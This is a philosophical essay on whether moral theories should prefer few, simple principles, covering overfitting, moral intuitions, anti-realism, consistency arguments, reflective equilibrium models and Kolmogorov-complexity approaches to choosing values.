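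He gives three kinds of evidence that moral intuitions are often wrong. People once accepted practices that now seem morally absurd. Psychologists have found that irrelevant factors affect our judgments. Philosophers have proved that some sets of moral convictions are inconsistent, even though each seems compelling by itself. Many of these proofs concern population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist.

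Beckstead uses an example from mathematics to answer a possible objection, that moral philosophy shouldn't follow the rules of an experimental science because we do it by reflection. Suppose we suspect that every differentiable function is continuous but can't prove it, so we test individual functions. An apparent counterexample should worry us much less if our test for continuity fails 20% of the time than if it never fails. This is a good answer, since mathematicians also rely on reflection and not on experiments.

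It matters whether the errors in our moral intuitions are independent. Independent errors tend to cancel out when we consult many intuitions, but our intuitions may share a bias, and consulting more intuitions with the same bias won't correct it. Suppose that two of our ten judgments depend on a bias in favour of people close to us, so that they are either both right or both wrong, with a 10% chance of both being wrong. If a single principle conflicts with just these two, the odds are about 2.2 to 1 in its favour, whereas they would be 4.5 to 1 against it if the errors were independent.

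Shared biases can also make a false principle look better. If we tend to think that whatever disgusts us is wrong, "disgusting acts are wrong" will fit many of our judgments. This simple principle will also predict our judgments about new cases, but it may describe only our bias. Like the conservationists who mistake mullet for sea bass, we won't find the error by collecting more judgments of the same kind.

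Beckstead's argument supports relying more on priors, but it doesn't support any particular priors. He suggests giving more weight to our background theories, hunches and standards for judging theories, "perhaps including simplicity". He also thinks that judgments about both general principles and cases are less reliable than most people believe. So a utilitarian can't dismiss every judgment about an awkward case as a bias while treating the principle of utility as obvious.

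### Moral theories that fit too well

Philosophers often reject a theory because of one convincing counterexample. Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, argues that this method is dangerous even if our judgments are usually right. Suppose we have 60 thought experiments, and our judgment about each has an independent 95% chance of being correct. The probability that all 60 are correct is less than 5%, so if we require a theory to fit every judgment, we will almost certainly reject the true one.

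Williamson's main example is the attempt to define knowledge. Many philosophers once defined it as justified true belief. But suppose Anna looks at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. She has a justified true belief about the time, yet most people would say she doesn't know it. Philosophers added conditions to exclude such cases, others found new counterexamples, and the definitions became more and more complicated. Williamson compares this to overfitting in science. Mistaken data are easier to notice with a less flexible theory, because the theory can't adjust to fit them.

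Williamson takes his examples from outside ethics. Greco's (2025) review, *Timothy Williamson, Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, places the finished book's case studies in metaphysics, epistemology and the philosophy of language. But moral philosophers often proceed in a similar way. Most people think it would be wrong to push a man off a footbridge to his death, even if this would stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Zhao notes that philosophers have explained this judgment with rules against using people as a means, starting a harmful process or assaulting someone, among other proposals. We could combine these rules and add exceptions until they matched all our judgments about trolleys. The result would probably match our judgments about new cases less well than a simpler rule would.

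This is a good reason to avoid a separate rule for every case, but it doesn't justify having only one principle. A theory with one principle may be too simple, just as a straight line is too simple to fit a strongly curved relation. It is also hard to count a moral theory's adjustable parts. Williamson admits that we can rarely do this in philosophy, and that the count can mislead even in science, where a wave with few parameters can be very flexible.

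We also can't save a simple theory just by calling its counterexamples biases. In *Heuristics* (2023), Williamson distinguishes genuine counterexamples from "fool's counterexamples", which only seem genuine. But he doesn't think that the simple definition of knowledge was right. Anyone who does should identify the mental shortcut that misleads us about the clock, give independent evidence that we use it, and show how it produces the mistake. A utilitarian who says that we are wrong about the footbridge should do the same.

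Pluralists may have a similar problem. In *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2025), Williamson discusses our habit of weighing reasons as if on a scale. This assumes that reasons add up, which they don't always do. For example, a headache may give you a reason to take either of two painkillers, but no reason to take both if they are dangerous together. If Ross's duties sometimes interact like this, we can't work out what to do by adding up their weights. A pluralist would then need rules for how duties combine, which would make the theory more complicated than a list of duties.

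### The case for one basic principle

The philosopher Brad Hooker tries to keep both the ordinary duties and a single basic principle. According to his theory, rule consequentialism, an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would have the best consequences if nearly everyone accepted them. These might include rules against lying and breaking promises, so the theory can give the same verdicts as Ross's in most cases. Hooker claims that it also explains why Ross's duties belong on the list.

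Stratton-Lake, in *Recalcitrant Pluralism*, argues that duties like Ross's are difficult to unify in this way. He thinks the reason we ought to do something should be connected with the reason a good person would do it, and with the reason others have to resent us if we don't. If Anna stays home, her father resents her because she broke her promise to him. It would be strange for him to resent her because a rule about promises has good consequences. If the promise itself makes it wrong to stay home, Hooker's principle may match Ross's judgments without correctly explaining them. Zhao's calculation wouldn't reflect this problem, because it counts only whether a theory gives the right verdicts.

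In *Why One Basic Principle?*, Brand-Ballard (2007) defends Hooker against Stratton-Lake and other pluralists by arguing that a single basic principle has practical advantages. People overlook these advantages because they appear mainly when we ask whether our basic duties support some further duty, such as a duty to keep a friend's messages private. A rule consequentialist can ask whether a rule requiring this would have good consequences, while a pluralist may have to consider loyalty, harm and honesty separately and then decide which matters most.

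This is an advantage for someone trying to settle such a question, but Brand-Ballard's argument is about how useful a single principle is, and a realist also wants to know whether the principle is true. Ross could agree that one principle would make these decisions easier and still believe that we have several basic duties.

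## Choosing values if there are no moral facts

If there are no moral truths, we can't defend a simple moral theory by saying it is more likely to be true, but we might have other reasons to want simple values. Zhao considers whether simple theories are more useful, whether simplicity is itself a moral requirement, and whether liking simplicity is reason enough. He argues that none of these would justify giving up many of our existing judgments to get a simpler theory.

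Zhao uses "anti-realists" to mean people who deny that there are moral truths in any demanding sense. They include error theorists, who think moral claims are untrue because they rest on a false assumption, and non-cognitivists, who think moral claims express attitudes such as disapproval. Error theorists often conclude that nothing is right or wrong. This view is extremely simple, but they accept it because of what they think moral language assumes, not because it is simple.

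Carlsmith, in *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?*, compares the problem to curve fitting. When a smooth curve misses a few points, a scientist can say that those measurements are probably wrong. But if Anna's judgments about her promises don't measure anything, she could do whatever seems best each Sunday, which would fit her judgments perfectly. A statistician would call this policy overfitted, but overfitting is bad because it leads to false conclusions, and Anna's policy can't do that if there are no moral facts.

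### Simple theories can be hard to use

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thinks simplicity is a reason to use a scientific theory, but not a reason to believe it. The same might be true in ethics. Everyday morality includes fairness, avoiding harm, promoting the general good and special obligations to people close to us. Nobody can say exactly what fairness is, and these duties can conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who felt equally bound to join the French Resistance and to stay home with his mother. A single principle might have settled what he should do.

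Zhao replies that people usually make moral judgments quickly and without effort. The mental processes behind these judgments are hard to write down as a theory because they are complicated, but people can still use them easily. Utilitarianism is a simpler theory to write down, but using it is hard because we would have to work out the consequences of every available act. Utilitarians since John Stuart Mill have therefore advised people to follow everyday rules instead.

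This reply is convincing for most decisions, though it doesn't help Sartre's student. A stronger practical argument is that people who live together benefit from shared rules that everyone can learn and check. But ten short rules, such as "keep your promises", may be easier to learn and check than one principle that requires calculation. So the argument supports having simple rules, but not having few basic principles.

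Zhao also objects that ease of use seems the wrong kind of reason for a moral belief. If you think it is permissible to kill one person to save five, you don't support your view by saying that it follows from a convenient theory. Anti-realists could answer that, without moral truths, it is unclear what the right kind of reason would be. They would still have to say how much weight to give convenience relative to fit. Realists can measure both simplicity and fit by how much they raise a theory's probability, but anti-realists have no common measure.

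### Distinctions that nothing deeper explains

The philosopher Shelly Kagan rejects "dangling distinctions", his term for distinctions we treat as morally important although no more general distinction explains why. He imagines a slaveholder who finds that a principle based on skin colour matches all his intuitions about whom he must help, but this match does nothing to justify the principle.

A ban on dangling distinctions would make moral theories simpler. We could keep a distinction only if we could derive it from a broader one, which we might have to derive from a broader one still, and we would end up with a few basic distinctions. Kagan uses the ban to reject the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, as part of an argument for maximising good consequences.

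Kagan may think that theories with dangling distinctions are less likely to be true. That reason wouldn't help an anti-realist, who could instead support the ban on such distinctions by appealing to fairness. If we blame Tom for breaking a promise to a friend but don't blame Jane for doing the same, we should be able to point to a relevant difference between them.

Zhao replies that most people keep many dangling distinctions even after thinking about them, such as those between friends and strangers or between themselves and others. We also think that someone who lets an innocent person drown is callous, but that someone who holds them under the water is a monster. If we found that no deeper principle explains this difference, we might sensibly conclude that it doesn't need explaining. People who are more confident about the drowning case than about the ban on such distinctions should give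 up the ban.

Kagan himself accepts that justifications have to end somewhere, and he treats the difference between maximising the good and failing to do so as basic. Once we allow one unexplained distinction, we need a reason to prefer one distinction to five. We can't answer that fewer is better without assuming the preference for simplicity that the argument was meant to support.

This defeats a general ban, but we may still want to abandon particular distinctions when we learn where they came from. Carlsmith (2023), in *Seeing more whole*, imagines someone who is horrified to hear about a dog in a crate too small for it to roll over, but feels little about pigs in similar crates. On reflection, they find that they care about whichever animals their culture values. They might then decide to care about pigs too. This would make their values simpler, but their reason for dropping the distinction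 would be that they didn't endorse its source. Someone who did endorse the source could reasonably keep the distinction.

### A taste for order

Bennett wanted general principles because he wanted his attitudes to fit together. Others may want the opposite. Zhao quotes Nietzsche, who called the will to a system "a lack of integrity". If simplicity is a matter of taste, Bennett doesn't have to justify his preference, but he can't expect others to share it.

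Zhao thinks this is a problem because moral judgments are about what other people should do and when we may blame them. He appeals to the philosopher David Enoch's principle that when our preferences conflict with other people's and the decision affects them, we should look for an impartial solution. If everyone else in a group wants to go to the park, you shouldn't insist that they all watch a film with you. Similarly, someone who becomes a utilitarian because they like simple theories shouldn't condemn people who refuse to kill one person to save five.

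This objection doesn't apply if Anna only wants a few principles for her own life. It also can't be right to give up every moral preference that most people don't share, because an anti-realist who opposed slavery where nearly everyone accepted it would then have had to stay silent. Zhao could answer that this person's concern for the slaves is a much better reason to make demands on others than a liking for tidy theories.

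Carlsmith also doubts that a taste for order is strong enough to outweigh things like suffering and death, even in private choices. Someone with this taste can count it as one consideration, but it would rarely overturn a judgment they care about.

### Consistency has a better claim

Bennett asked what is so bad about an inconsistent morality if no morality can be true. The philosopher Allan Gibbard answers that morality is supposed to guide action, and a theory on which the same act is both right and wrong gives no clear guidance.

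Carlsmith goes further and argues that consistency isn't a preference at all. Consider three claims that many people find plausible:

1. It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit.
2. It is permissible to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
3. There is no morally significant difference between these cases.

Suppose we decide to blame people who let a nearby child drown, not to blame people who buy suits, and to treat the two groups alike. Nobody can do all three, so even an anti-realist who doesn't mind being inconsistent has to give up at least one.

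But this doesn't support simplicity. We could restore consistency by deciding that distance matters, which would make our values more complicated. A separate verdict for every possible case would also be consistent, as long as no two verdicts conflicted.

Preferences that go in a circle are a harder case. Suppose Ben prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears, pears to grapes and grapes to apples. If he pays a cent for each trade he likes, he can end up with the fruit he started with and four cents less. Carlsmith finds this "money pump" argument less persuasive than he once did. Ben could notice the circle and stop trading, and such situations are rare. To break the circle, Ben would also have to give up a preference he really has, which might matter more to him than a few cents.

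Carlsmith thinks a comparison of lotteries makes a better argument. Suppose one lottery gives Ben apples if a fair coin lands heads and pears if it lands tails, and another gives him oranges on heads and grapes on tails. Ben prefers the first lottery because he prefers apples to oranges and pears to grapes. But if the second lottery's prizes are swapped, so that it gives grapes on heads and oranges on tails, he prefers the second, because he prefers grapes to apples and oranges to pears. If the swap shouldn't matter, since the coin is fair, then Ben prefers each lottery to the other. He must either give up his circular preferences or reject a very plausible principle about lotteries. This is a good reason to avoid circular preferences, but not a reason to have few preferences or simple ones.

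### Borrowing the realist's argument

Some non-cognitivists, known as quasi-realists, think they can talk about moral truth as freely as realists do. On their view, "it is true that lying is wrong" means no more than "lying is wrong", which expresses an attitude. They might therefore restate the probability argument for a single principle without mentioning moral facts, by saying that injuring people, breaking promises and being ungrateful are more likely to all be wrong if morality has one basic principle than if it has many separate duties.

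Zhao doubts that they can do this. They would need to make sense of degrees of moral belief, and of degrees of belief in one moral claim given another. They would also need a reason why these degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability.

The first difficulty, raised by the philosopher Michael Smith, is that if moral judgments are desires, they seem to have no feature that represents how confident we are. Confidence is separate from how serious we think a wrong is, since you might be certain that a white lie is slightly wrong but unsure whether eating meat is very wrong. The strength of a desire can represent seriousness, and its stability can represent how easily we would change our minds, but confidence needs a third feature. One suggestion was to measure it by how strong a moral desire is compared with the person's other desires, but then falling in love, which gives people strong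 new desires, would make them less confident in all their moral judgments.

Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, gives up that theory, which he had once held, and proposes that quasi-realists measure confidence as realists often do, by how people would bet. Suppose Anna believes that a certain lie will gain her 1 unit of something she values if lying is permissible, but cost her 9 units if lying is wrong, perhaps because she expects punishment in an afterlife. If p is her confidence that lying is wrong, her expected gain from the lie is

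(1 − p) − 9p = 1 − 10p

She will therefore tell the lie only if p is below 10%. Most people don't have such beliefs, so Ridge asks what they would choose if they did. The method doesn't depend on whether a moral belief is an attitude or a description of a fact.

It also suggests answers to Zhao's other worries. We could measure conditional confidence with bets that we cancel if the condition is false. On one account Ridge discusses, we interpret people by finding the desires and degrees of belief that make the most sense of their choices as attempts to get what they want. The rules of probability are part of this method, so they apply to moral beliefs too.

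Ridge's proposal does a lot to answer the charge that quasi-realists can't account for degrees of moral belief. It assumes they can explain moral beliefs with "if" in them, which is a well-known difficulty for non-cognitivists. It also has problems that realists share. For example, believing that you would be punished for lying might change how wrong you think lying is.

But the argument for simple theories needs more than a set of probabilities. It also treats our judgments as evidence, on the assumption that we are more likely to judge an act wrong if it is wrong. A realist can say that some of our judgments fail to match the facts, but a quasi-realist has to explain why disapproving of broken promises is evidence that breaking them is wrong. They can say that they trust their own disapproval, but this trust is another attitude. The argument may then show that a principle follows from attitudes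 they already have, but it gives someone who lacks those attitudes no reason to adopt them.

### Values we would accept on reflection

Constructivists think that moral truths depend on us. On one version, they are whatever principles we would accept after enough careful reflection. Zhao counts many such views as realist, because they accept that there are moral truths in a demanding sense. So a constructivist could use the probability argument to predict where reflection will lead. Whether we end up with only a few principles then depends on how we reflect, and we can make the result simpler by reflecting in a way that favours simplicity.

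We can see this in a computer model from Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*. Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting principles and particular judgments to each other until they fit. The model scores each combination of a theory and a set of judgments by

0.35 × fit + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

Fit is how well the theory matches the current judgments. Systematicity is higher for theories with fewer principles and more implications. Faithfulness is how well the current judgments preserve the original ones.

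In one example, an agent starts with five judgments. Principle A implies the first three but contradicts the fourth, and principle B implies the last three but contradicts the second. The agent first adopts B and keeps the first judgment as a separate principle. It then drops the first judgment because the gain in systematicity outweighs the loss of fit. It ends up with B alone, having reversed its second judgment and abandoned its first. A alone would have scored equally well, and the computer chooses between the two at random.

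Beisbart and colleagues chose the weights themselves and report that a range of similar weights gives the same results. But an agent who cared less about systematicity could have kept the first judgment, and nothing in the model makes that a mistake. If there are moral truths that don't depend on reflection, at most one of A and B is correct despite the tie, while a person who is choosing values might have to accept that both are equally good.

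Carlsmith's own answer is close to constructivism. He thinks we should look for general patterns in our values to understand what our choices add up to, and then decide whether to keep making them. A person who says all men are equal but owns slaves has a false picture of what he values. He could find this out by comparing his principle with his behaviour, even if there are no moral facts.

This is a good reason for Anna to look for patterns in how she treats people. But a simple description of her values is useful here only if it is accurate. Carlsmith warns against distorting or simplifying ourselves to make our values easier to see. He also accepts that we have to weigh self-understanding against everything else we care about. He values it highly, but someone else might give it less weight.

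### Choosing the shortest values

A more formal proposal is to choose the values with the lowest Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky's essay *Fake Utility Functions* criticises people who think they have found one great moral principle from which all other values follow. Someone who accepts that human desires are complex could still reply that, among the values we could bring ourselves to hold, we should choose the simplest.

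If we followed only this rule, we would care about nothing, since a program that gives every outcome the same value is about as short as a program can be. This can happen even if we choose only among combinations of our existing desires. Suppose Anna's desire for company gives visiting her father a value of 1 and staying home a value of 0, while her desire for solitude gives them 0 and 1. If she can choose the weight of each desire, she gets the simplest result by weighting them equally. Visiting and staying home then both have a value of 1/2, so she no longer cares which she does.

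We could instead exclude indifference because nobody could accept it. The simplest remaining option might be to care only about sugar. If we exclude that too, we are using our present attitudes to decide which values are acceptable.

A more natural solution is to count these attitudes directly. We could choose the values with the lowest score, where

score = length in bits + λ × number of conflicts with our judgments

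Here λ is the number of bits we would accept to avoid one conflict. Suppose we have judgments about 200 cases and four sets of values to choose from.

| Values | Length in bits | Conflicts | Lowest score when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care about nothing | 10 | 200 | below 0.64 |
| One principle | 100 | 60 | between 0.64 and 5 |
| A short list of duties | 300 | 20 | between 5 and 85 |
| A separate verdict for each case | 2,000 | 0 | above 85 |

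Realists can calculate λ. If they halve a theory's prior probability for each extra bit, and each judgment has an independent probability e of being mistaken, then

λ = log₂[(1 − e) / e]

An error rate of 10% gives a λ of about 3.2, which favours the single principle, while a rate of 1% gives about 6.6, which favours the short list. Realists may disagree about the error rate, but on their view there is a fact about what it is.

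If there are no moral truths, our judgments have no error rate, so we can't calculate λ this way. Anna could set λ by how much she dislikes complicated values, but it would then be one more value for her to choose. If she chose it by simplicity too, she might pick zero, and under the rule she would again care about nothing. The lengths are also partly arbitrary, because they depend on which universal machine we choose.

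Beisbart and colleagues reward theories that answer more questions, which would penalize an empty theory. But the single principle "everything is permissible" answers every question about what is permissible, so to reject it we would still need to count its conflicts with our judgments.

### Breaking ties

Zhao suggests that anti-realists might still use simplicity to choose between theories that fit our judgments equally well. This avoids the problem of setting λ, because we don't have to give up any judgments. If two sets of values agree about every case Anna could face, she can choose the one that is easier to remember without changing what she does.

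The choice matters more if the two sets agree only about the cases she has considered. Suppose "keep promises to your family" and "keep promises to your family except in leap years" both fit all of Anna's judgments. She would surely choose the first, but probably because nothing she cares about makes leap years special. She might prefer a longer rule that made an exception for promises her father no longer wants her to keep. She can find out by imagining such a case or waiting until one arises.

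Simplicity could settle the matter if she considered the case and still had no preference. The simpler rule would then save her some trouble and might help her understand her own choices. If she didn't care about either benefit, she would have no reason to choose it.
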